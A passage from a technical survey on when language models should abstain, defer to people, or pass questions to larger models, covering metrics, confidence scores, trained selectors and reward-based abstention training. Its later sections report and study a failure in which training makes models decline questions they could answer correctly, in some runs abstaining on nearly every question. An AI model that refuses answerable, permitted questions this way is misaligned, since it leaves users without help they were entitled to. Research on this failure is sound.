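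### How a good AUROC can hide failure at strict limits

AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one right and one wrong answer, but meeting a strict limit on selective risk depends mostly on the few errors with the highest scores.

Suppose a second score for the same 1,000 answers has only three values. The highest value covers 600 answers, of which 30 are wrong; the middle value covers 200, of which 50 are wrong; and the lowest covers 200, of which 120 are wrong. If the system can only accept or reject whole groups, the two scores compare as follows:

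| | Original score, five groups | Second score, three groups |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Answer rate with risk limited to 10% | 60% | 80% |
| Answer rate with risk limited to 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Answer rate with risk limited to 2% | 20% | 0% |

The second score looks better until selective risk is limited to 2%, when it becomes useless. Its selective risk cannot fall below 5%, because 30 errors share the top value with 570 right answers and no threshold can separate them. Semantic entropy can easily produce such ties, since it is exactly zero for every question on which all ten samples agree.

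The area under the risk curve (AURC) gives more weight to errors in the answers ranked as most confident. *UtilityBench* (2026) expresses it as a weighted sum of the errors, where an error at rank i of N answers adds (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/N) / N. The excess area (E-AURC) subtracts the area that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have, which reduces the influence of the model's accuracy.

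In the example, the excess area is 0.059 for the original score and 0.055 for the second, so this measure also slightly favors the second score, which fails at 2%. The excess area also still depends partly on accuracy. A useless score has an excess area of about 0.18 if 20% of the answers are wrong and 0.35 if half are, so the measure is safest for comparing scores on the same answers.

Even an excellent ranking can't help much if the model is nearly always wrong. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters ranked its answers on rare diseases with an AUROC of 0.905. The 10% of answers it was most confident about were still far less accurate than a safe system would need, because so few of its answers were right. If a model gets 5 of 100 questions right, at least half of its 10 most confident answers must be wrong.

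On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses also limit how high the AUROC can go. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) estimates that 53% of Gemma-3-12B's right answers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, were lucky guesses. Nothing in the model's output could distinguish these from wrong guesses, which limits the AUROC to 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which is closer to the highest achievable score than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

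### Confidently wrong answers in four small models

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and Ministral 8B for this kind of failure. It uses 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (multiple-choice medical questions turned into open ones). In each set, 70% of the questions are for training, 15% for setting thresholds and 15% for testing. A language model grades the answers.

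They tested three scores based on entropy or likelihood: the average log-probability, semantic entropy from ten samples, and a probe that predicts whether semantic entropy will be high. They also trained a correctness probe, which reads the model's activations just before the answer begins, and used logistic regression to combine its score with each of the other three.

On TriviaQA, the best score depended on the model:

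| Model | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of correctness probe | AUROC of both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Many of Qwen's answers, both right and confidently wrong, had a semantic entropy near zero. The correctness probe gave these answers different scores, often rating the wrong ones as riskier.

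With Ministral on BioASQ, such errors kept all three entropy-based scores from bringing selective risk below 15% at a useful answer rate. When Phillips and colleagues set the threshold for a stricter target, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above that target. Adding the correctness probe lowered the minimum achievable risk and brought the error rate closer to the target.

To measure this, they average the gap between the target and actual selective risk over targets from 5% to 30%, and call the result the target calibration error. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced this error from 0.071 to 0.061 and the excess area from 0.132 to 0.114. But AUROC worsened from 0.811 to 0.791, so a builder using AUROC alone would have rejected the combination.

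Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combined scores generally outperform entropy alone, with semantic entropy on MedicalQA as the clearest exception. The models answered only 17% to 23% of those questions correctly, and the paper suggests that such low accuracy makes a correctness probe harder to calibrate. For Ministral, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the target calibration error from 0.196 to 0.532.

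The detailed results support adding the probe to log-probability, which takes little compute, more strongly than adding it to semantic entropy. Across the 12 combinations of model and question set, the probe improved the AUROC of log-probability in 10. It improved the AUROC of semantic entropy in only five, all with Qwen or Gemma. It improved semantic entropy's excess area in seven and its target calibration error in five.

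Many of these differences are small compared with the sampling error, since each test set had only 150 questions. At an answer rate of 20%, a single error changes the selective risk by more than three percentage points. A builder would need to repeat the comparison on the model they plan to use, with more questions.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Phillips and colleagues warn that larger models may fail differently. Some evidence suggests that larger models still give confidently wrong answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that models repeated in all 15 samples. As Qwen and Llama models grew, up to 72 billion parameters, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Other errors fell sharply, so repeated errors made up a growing share of the mistakes.

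In tests on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on the others. Tan and colleagues had selected the repeated errors for their consistency, so semantic entropy was bound to do badly on them. But probes also did worse on these errors, which suggests that the models' activations contain less evidence of them as well.

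A second model can help detect repeated errors, because models tend to repeat different ones. Llama 3.1 70B repeated an error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model's activations, the AUROC on repeated errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, complicate the choice of score. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on a set of math problems, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. Agreement still ranked the answers well, but slightly less well than with reasoning off. On the other four benchmarks combined, the larger model's AUROC fell from 0.893 to 0.830.

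The answer's log-probability was less reliable. In a score that combined six signals for the 8-billion-parameter model, a high log-probability counted in favor of an answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. Althoubi attributes this to the reasoning having already settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so that the final probability shows only how firmly the answer was settled. Anyone who switches on a reasoning mode should therefore check the score again, including whether high values still mean that an answer is more likely to be right.

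Output length is a useful baseline because it is trivial to measure. In Althoubi's tests, shorter outputs were more likely to be right, and length alone reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one set of competition math problems. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" reached an AUROC of 0.807 for one model, but this fell to 0.474 after a correction for length. Of the scores tested, length usually lost the most performance when moved to a different benchmark.

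Stated confidence works better for reasoning models than results elsewhere might suggest. Kumaran found that it separated right from wrong answers better than log-probability did in four of seven comparisons, although it predicted whether the model would later abstain better than it predicted correctness.

It also combines well with agreement. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks, and averaged the two scores:

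| AUROC | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Science and engineering | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Combining both scores with two samples worked better than using either score alone with eight, and took about a quarter of the compute. The exact weighting of the scores made little difference. The gain was smaller outside math, and on law questions the combined score reached only 0.65 with two samples and 0.68 with eight.

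## Separate models that decide when to reject or pass on a question

A confidence threshold bases abstention on a single number, often from a model trained for another purpose. A builder can instead train a second model, called a rejector or selector, to decide which questions the system should answer. This model can learn to detect problems that the confidence score misses, such as a topic on which the answering model gives wrong answers with high confidence.

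Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, set out an objective for training the two together. A predictor h chooses the label, a rejector r produces a number, and the system answers only if r(x) is above zero. The loss on each input is

- 1 if the system answers and h is wrong;
- c if the system abstains;
- 0 if the system answers and h is right.

If the predictor were optimal and its probabilities exact, the rejector would not help, because the best policy would be Chow's rule with a threshold of 1 − c.

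Real predictors are more limited. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and the predictor can only choose one cut-off, labelling everything to its right positive and everything to its left negative. Its confidence is the distance from the cut-off. If the labels on the far left are mixed, the system should abstain there. But a confidence threshold can only reject a band around the cut-off, so the system would keep answering on the far left, where confidence is high. A rejector with its own cut-off can reject the far left instead, as Cortes and colleagues show with a similar case.

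Training on this loss directly is hard. The loss jumps between 0, c and 1 and is flat everywhere else, so a small change to either model usually has no effect on it, and the training algorithm can't tell which way to go. Cortes and colleagues therefore minimize a surrogate, a convex function that is never below the true loss. For labels y of +1 or −1, one version is

max(1 + ½(r(x) − y·h(x)), c(1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0).

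The first term is large when the rejector favors answering and the predictor is wrong, and the second is large when the rejector strongly favors abstaining. Cortes and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor and rejector under this surrogate make the same decisions as the best pair under the true loss.

That proof covers tasks with two labels. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) develops surrogate losses for more labels, both for training the two models together and for training a rejector when the predictor is already fixed. The second approach suits language models, which most builders can't retrain. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023) also derives a convex surrogate loss for a fixed predictor. Its rejector is trained for one target precision, with the threshold set at zero, so a builder who later wants a different error rate may need to train another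 rejector.

### Training for a fixed answer rate

Some builders know how many questions they can afford to decline, but not what an abstention costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, train an image classifier for a chosen answer rate. The network has one output for the label and another for whether to answer, and its main loss is

selective risk + λ × max(0, target answer rate − actual answer rate)².

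They compare this to an exam on ten topics in which students have to answer questions on only five. A student who studies just the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studies all ten. A third output, used only in training, labels every image. Without it, the network would settle on a subset of easy images before it had learned useful features.

The trained network still misses its target answer rate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a version trained to answer 75% of the time answered on 80% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by resetting the threshold on n held-out images. The images need no labels, because the answer rate doesn't depend on which answers are right. With probability 1 − δ, the new answer rate is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the target, which is about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 images and δ = 5%.

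After this correction, SelectiveNet's selective risk at an answer rate of 80% was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for a threshold on softmax confidence, the probability of the most likely class. But this improvement may not come from the selection output. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) concludes that such methods do well because their training produces a better classifier, and that ranking the same classifier's answers by softmax confidence works better than using the selection output.

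Simple confidence scores also did well in a larger comparison. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini et al., 2024) tested 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables. Between 8 and 14 methods were statistically tied for best, depending on the task and answer rate. Softmax confidence, from one network or averaged over several, had the lowest average error. One of the worst methods, REG, trains a separate model to predict the classifier's loss. On tasks with more than two classes, REG's error relative to always guessing the most common class was 0.256 at answer rates of both 99% and 70%, so abstaining more often did not reduce it. With softmax confidence, the same measure fell from 0.197 to 0.127. REG was at a disadvantage because it trains the classifier on only half of the data.

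### A trained selector for a language model

A trained selector may help a language model more than it helps a classifier, because a classifier's confidence already comes from training on labels for the task, while a language model's usually doesn't. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, by Terven and colleagues, tests this with Qwen3-14B on short factual questions, without search.

The selector is a copy of the same model with a small set of extra trainable weights. Terven and colleagues generated four answers to each of 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and trained the selector to predict which answers were right. The filter it is compared with uses P(True) from the original model. They calibrated both scores on another 500 questions. Each system answers only if its estimated chance of being right is above a threshold of 0.65 or 0.85. The scoring rescales the cost rule, so at the 0.85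 threshold a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85.

Averaged over the two thresholds and three training runs, the selector raised the answer rate on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions from 20.2% to 30.9%. Selective risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%, and the average score rose from 0.024 to 0.042 points per question. The separate thresholds give a clearer picture:

| Test and threshold | Filter: answer rate | Filter: selective risk | Selector: answer rate | Selector: selective risk |
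|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

At a threshold of 0.65, the two systems answered about equally often and the selector made fewer errors. Nearly all of the gain in answer rate came at 0.85, where the filter gave only two answers. Lowering the filter's threshold would have produced more answers, so the headline figures exaggerate the difference in answer rate. The selector does rank answers better, with an AUROC of 0.852 against 0.779 for the filter. On a smaller panel of 200 questions with a threshold of 0.75, the selector answered 33.5% with a selective risk of 10.9%, while the filter answered 23.5% with a risk of 17.0%.

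When Terven and colleagues refit the original P(True) score on the same 8,000 labels, the results hardly changed, so the extra labels alone don't explain the improvement. The selector seems to have learned something about the questions and answers that P(True) didn't capture.

The selector did badly on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Terven and colleagues did not recalibrate it for this dataset. It still ranked answers better than the filter did, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648. But only 54% of its answers were right at the 0.65 threshold and 66% at 0.85, so it lost points at both. Its average score was −0.012 and the filter's was −0.031, both worse than always abstaining.

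Some of these errors came from the grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer. A person working with ChatGPT's suggested labels checked 150 responses and found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. Correcting them barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA but raised its NQ-Open score to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether answering was better than always abstaining.

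Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B itself to abstain, with the scoring rule as the reward. They tested three changes to the training method. Each raised the average score on TriviaQA, but the direction of the effect varied between runs and all three 99% intervals included zero. The four resulting versions all scored below the simple filter on TriviaQA, although their 12 training runs took 23.7 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for the three selector runs. The training may have struggled because it compares several responses to the same question. If none of them is an abstention, a higher penalty lowers all their rewards equally and doesn't affect what the model learns. These runs were small, so they don't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning.

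### Passing a question to a person

If a model can pass a question to a person, the value of doing so depends on how likely that person is to answer correctly. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that the most accurate system defers to the person when they are at least as likely as the model to be right. A threshold on the model's confidence doesn't account for how likely the person is to be right.

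At a hypothetical hospital help desk, a model can pass questions to a pharmacist. The desk receives 100 questions about billing and 100 about drug interactions. The model would get 70 of the billing questions right and the pharmacist 50. On drug interactions, the model would get 85 right and the pharmacist 97.

| Questions passed to the pharmacist | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 155 |
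| Billing | 135 |
| Drug interactions | 167 |
| All | 147 |

The model is less confident about billing than about drugs, so a confidence threshold would pass the billing questions on first and make the system worse than the model alone. The model should answer the billing questions and pass on the ones about drugs. If it could only abstain instead of passing questions on, it should decline the billing questions.

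Passing on a question also takes up the pharmacist's time. If a wrong answer loses L points and each handover loses h points, passing on a question is worthwhile when the pharmacist's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than h/(1 + L). With L = 9 and h = 1, the gap must be above 10 percentage points. The gap on the drug questions is 12 percentage points, so they are still worth passing on.

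Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier with one extra output, which means "pass on". The training data records the right label for each example and whether the expert got it right. The loss is

−log(output for the right label) − [expert right] × log(output for "pass on"),

where the outputs sum to 1 and the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. If the expert is right with probability q, the ideal output for a label with probability p is p/(1 + q), and the ideal output for "pass on" is q/(1 + q). For the drug questions, these are 0.43 and 0.49, so the system passes them on.

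A simpler method trains one model to do the task and another to predict when the expert is right, then compares their confidence. With unlimited data and flexible models, this leads to the same decisions as training the two together. But when trained separately, the first model may use its limited capacity on cases the expert could handle. In simulations with simple linear models, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average. On CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, its advantage averaged about one point but reached nearly eight in one test with 2,000 training images. On hate speech detection, the two methods performed about equally well.

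Accuracy alone doesn't show how much work a system leaves to people. In another CIFAR-10 experiment with a simulated human annotator, joint training reached 96.3% accuracy and the simpler method 95.1%. But the jointly trained system passed 48% of the images to the annotator, compared with about 21% for the simpler one. The annotator alone would have been 95.2% accurate, so the simpler method saved about four fifths of the human work with almost no loss of accuracy.

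Combining a model with a person can also increase unfairness. In the hate-speech experiment, the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets. The gap between the two rates was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for the simulated expert, but 0.449 for the simpler method of combining them.

### From a small language model to a larger one

The same reasoning applies to cascades, in which a model that uses less compute answers first and one that uses more takes over when the first has low confidence. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) found in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that deferring on low confidence often works very well, even though it doesn't account for the later model's errors. Rules trained to decide when to defer did significantly better when the later model was a specialist, the labels were noisy, or the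 test data differed from the training data.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for the accuracy gained by passing on the least confident questions instead of random ones. Averaged over all possible rates of passing on, the gain is

p₁(1 − p₁)(A₁ − ½) − p₂(1 − p₂)(A₂ − ½),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of questions that the small and large models get right, and A₁ and A₂ are the AUROCs of the small model's confidence score at predicting whether each of them is right. Suppose the small model gets 60% right, the large one gets 80% right, and A₁ is 0.8. If the score says nothing about the large model's errors (A₂ = 0.5), the gain is 7.2 percentage points. If the two models find the same questions hard and A₂ is 0.75, the gain drops to 3.2 points, because the system pays for the large model on many questions that it also gets wrong.

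This suggests training a score to predict how much the larger model would help. Bouchard compared this with training a score to predict whether the small model is right, using the same numerical representations of the question and answer for both. The table gives the accuracy gain, in percentage points, over the best single model at the same budget.

| Test | Best of five token-probability scores | Score trained on correctness | Score trained on benefit |
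|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA | 6.5 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| MATH | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

Training on benefit beat training on correctness on four of the five tests. It beat the best token-probability score, which needs no training, on only three, and by at most 0.7 points. Allowing more than two models in the cascade added at most 0.43 points and usually nothing.

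A cascade can't work if the first model's confidence doesn't indicate whether its answers are right. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), the small models' token probabilities were almost equally concentrated for right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them. Even accurate models can have this problem. *System Switch* (2026) tested several fast models backed by a slower reasoning model. For the two most accurate fast models without task-specific training, passing the least confident decisions to the slower model was no better than passing random ones.

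The larger model must also be better on the questions it receives. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small specialized model was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the much larger Gemma 4 31B. Using a learned rule to decide which questions to pass on did no better, within the margin of error, than using the small model's top probability. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that for three types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when the first model passed on 20% to 30% of cases. For another type, passing on any cases lowered accuracy.

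When these conditions hold, the savings can be large. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used stated confidence to decide which student work a small Claude model should pass to a larger one for grading. With a threshold meant to keep grading agreement within 0.02 of the larger model's, the cascade cost 76% less than always using the larger model and cut the median response time by 61%. The threshold was chosen on the evaluation data, but cross-validation suggested that this made little difference.

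## Training a language model to say it does not know

Developers can train a language model to write "I don't know" itself, instead of relying on an external filter or selector to withhold its answers. They can train it on labelled examples or reward it for abstaining on questions it would get wrong. Both methods require a way to identify which questions the model can't answer correctly, and both can produce a model that abstains far too often.

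### Learning from labelled examples

Ordinary fine-tuning pairs each training question with the right answer, whether or not the model knew it beforehand. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that this teaches a model to guess, because it never sees an example of admitting ignorance. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. The builder compares these answers with the reference answers and splits the questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong.
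3. Each training example consists of the question, the right answer, a prompt asking whether the model is sure, and either "I am sure" (if it was right) or "I am unsure" (if it was wrong).
4. The model is fine-tuned on both groups.

After training with the original method, the model always answers the question and then outputs whether it is sure. The probability of "sure" can contribute to a confidence score. Many later papers use a simpler version that replaces the answer with "I don't know".

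Zhang, Diao and colleagues compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning by average precision, which is higher when right answers rank above wrong ones. For their largest model, LLaMA-13B, R-Tuning raised average precision from 51.9 to 68.9 on MMLU subjects that were in the training data. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, it raised the score from 64.1 to 77.3 on topics left out of training. Results for the two smaller models ranged from 3.5 points worse to 2.3 points better.

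The labels are crude, because a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, sampled 256 responses to each question and marked it as unknown only if all of them were wrong. If the model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, this rule has a 92% chance of treating it as known, compared with 1% for a rule based on a single attempt. Neither rule accounts for how serious an error would be.

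The labels also go out of date, because they describe the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes what it can answer. A question marked "unsure" keeps that label even if the model learns to answer it halfway through training.

Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain on questions it could answer. After Wei and colleagues applied their version to factual questions, the model abstained on 91% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, though it had answered 83% of them correctly before training. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions also cut its math accuracy to 16%, so the "I don't know" labels were not the only cause of the lower accuracy.

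### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning does not require labelling the questions in advance. The model generates several responses to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Because the responses come from the current model, they reflect what it has learned so far.

TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the cost rule with a penalty of L = 1, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with the others in its group:

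advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, both responses get −1 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. With TruthRL's reward, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

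Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents to use:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

Compared with accuracy training, TruthRL halved the number of wrong answers and lost fewer than four right answers per 100 questions. On a subset so hard that almost no method got any right, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the accuracy-trained model was wrong on nearly every question.

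Wei and colleagues also tried labelling the questions the model did not know before training, then rewarding abstention on them. The average net score (right minus wrong) on four benchmarks fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels becoming outdated as the model's knowledge changed. The same labels raised the score from 4.5 to 11.7 when added to a reward based only on accuracy, which otherwise gave no credit for abstaining.

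*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) presents Reinforced Hesitation, a training method in which a wrong answer loses an adjustable number of points, L. The builder trains a separate model for each value of L. Mohamadi and colleagues first tested whether prompts alone would be enough to make models abstain. They told 11 models, all since superseded, about penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

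They then trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of L = 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its joint error rate fell below 2%.

The trade-off was less favorable on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Raising L from 0 to 10 cut Qwen3.5-4B's joint error rate from 11.4% to 2.75% and its selective risk from 11.4% to 4.2%. But the model abstained on 34% of the problems, and the share it answered correctly fell from about 89% to 63%. It lost roughly three right answers for each error it avoided, which is still worthwhile if the penalty for an error is ten times the reward for a right answer.

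A system can also use abstentions to decide when to try another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to the L = 10 model first. Whenever a model abstained, they passed the problem to one trained with a lower penalty. The full chain got 90.0% right with an average of 1.6 calls per problem, compared with 91.1% for taking the most common of 16 answers from the L = 0 model. But the last model in the chain hardly ever abstains, so the chain got 10.0% wrong. Without that model, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, close to the results of the L = 1 model alone (87.6% and 6.25%).

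Asking the same model again is riskier. On the puzzles, giving the L = 1 model up to 64 attempts at each question it declined raised the share of all questions it got right from 77.5% to 92.5%. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, but about a fifth of the newly answered questions were wrong.

### How training collapses into abstaining

Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model learned to abstain on everything when L = 20. With L = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 of training, but this rate fell to about 10% by step 300.

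Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always has the higher advantage in these groups, so the model may learn to abstain in general before it has learned which questions it can answer. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. In one of their runs with TruthRL's reward, the model came to abstain on every question. Every response then earned zero, so there were no differences in reward for the model to learn from.

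*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why a model can get stuck even before it abstains on 100% of questions. If the model answers with probability p, the training signal that changes p is multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. Training usually also includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The same factor multiplies the penalty's pull back toward the original answer rate, so that pull also weakens as the model answers less often.

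In their analysis, collapse can happen only if answering everything would lose points on average and the decisions on different questions are linked, so that discouraging answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones. The average reward can rise throughout the collapse, so a builder who watches only the reward would see an improvement. For example, if a model gets 40% of questions right and L = 1, it earns −0.2 points per question by answering everything and zero by answering nothing.

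Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from almost 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps, and even then its average probability of answering was 65%.

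These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but not how common it is. Che and colleagues used a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and made the model choose with its first token whether to answer or abstain. They did not test models that can abstain in their own words.

### When the penalty barely changes the answer rate

Even without a full collapse, a builder may be unable to control the answer rate by changing the reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the answer rate varied by less than five percentage points across the three in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. In another test, raising the abstention reward from −1 to −0.9 made the answer rate drop abruptly, but raising it further had little consistent effect.

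Part of the explanation may be GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the abstentions have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong answers −0.6. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are further apart, but the standard deviation grows in proportion, so the advantages are the same. In any group with just two kinds of outcome, it matters which has the higher reward but not by how much. The size of the penalty therefore matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

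Che and colleagues show that once answers become rare, this makes GRPO discourage a wrong answer exactly as strongly as it encourages a right one, whatever the penalty, because a group then usually contains at most one answer. Training therefore pushes the model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, even if a penalty of 9 calls for a threshold of 90%. This does no harm in TruthRL's standard setup, where the intended threshold is 50%.

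Other experiments found a much stronger response to the reward. When Wei and colleagues tried the same three abstention rewards on CRAG, the answer rate fell from 85% to 76% to 66%. Mohamadi and colleagues, who used a version of GRPO without the division, also got a wide range of answer rates. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, raised the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.3 in four steps on multiple-choice medical questions:

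| Abstention reward | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B abstains | 0% | 7% | 78% | 100% |
| Qwen-3-4B abstains | 0% | 6.5% | 16% | 41% |

The experiments used only about 100 test questions, but the changes in answer rate are too large to be due to chance. The reward can clearly affect the answer rate, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the training setup. A developer has to train a new model to try each setting.

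A single model that adjusts to a penalty stated in the prompt would avoid this. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one on MATH with penalties from 0 to 10, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across separately trained models. A model trained with one fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better.

### Three proposed remedies

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, changes the reward according to whether the model can currently answer the question. If at least one response in the group sampled for a question is right, right answers score 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both score −1. If none is right, abstentions score 1 and wrong answers score −1. Unlike R-Tuning's labels, this estimate of what the model can answer updates as the model learns.

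KARL also delays most of the pressure to abstain. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a reward for accuracy alone, under which groups of only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect. The second stage uses KARL's own reward for every question. On the search-engine questions in NQ, the results were:

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk | Right minus wrong |
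|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 59% | −16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 25% | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 28% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | 66% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 30% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 48% | 2.1 |

KARL answers more questions than TruthRL, and more of its answers are wrong. With Llama, KARL gives 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so it is better if L is below 1.5. With Qwen, most of the extra answers are wrong, so KARL does worse even at L = 1. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models, using a reliability score that gives more credit for answering.

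KARL's reward favors answering over abstaining. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right, a group of eight responses has a 57% chance of containing at least one right answer. If a group does contain one, KARL penalizes abstention as heavily as an error.

The evidence for training in two stages is better. Including the accuracy reward in the first stage raised the share of questions the Llama model answered from 50% to 59%, at the same selective risk of 28%. But when the first stage used only the accuracy reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because there were no abstentions left to reward.

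*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps TruthRL's rewards but adjusts the advantage of each abstention. It adds 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. The advantage of abstaining therefore rises by 1 when every attempt is wrong and falls by 1 when every attempt is right. Pan and colleagues first tried adding this amount to the abstention reward, but that shifted the group average, weakened the signal from right answers to hard questions, and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

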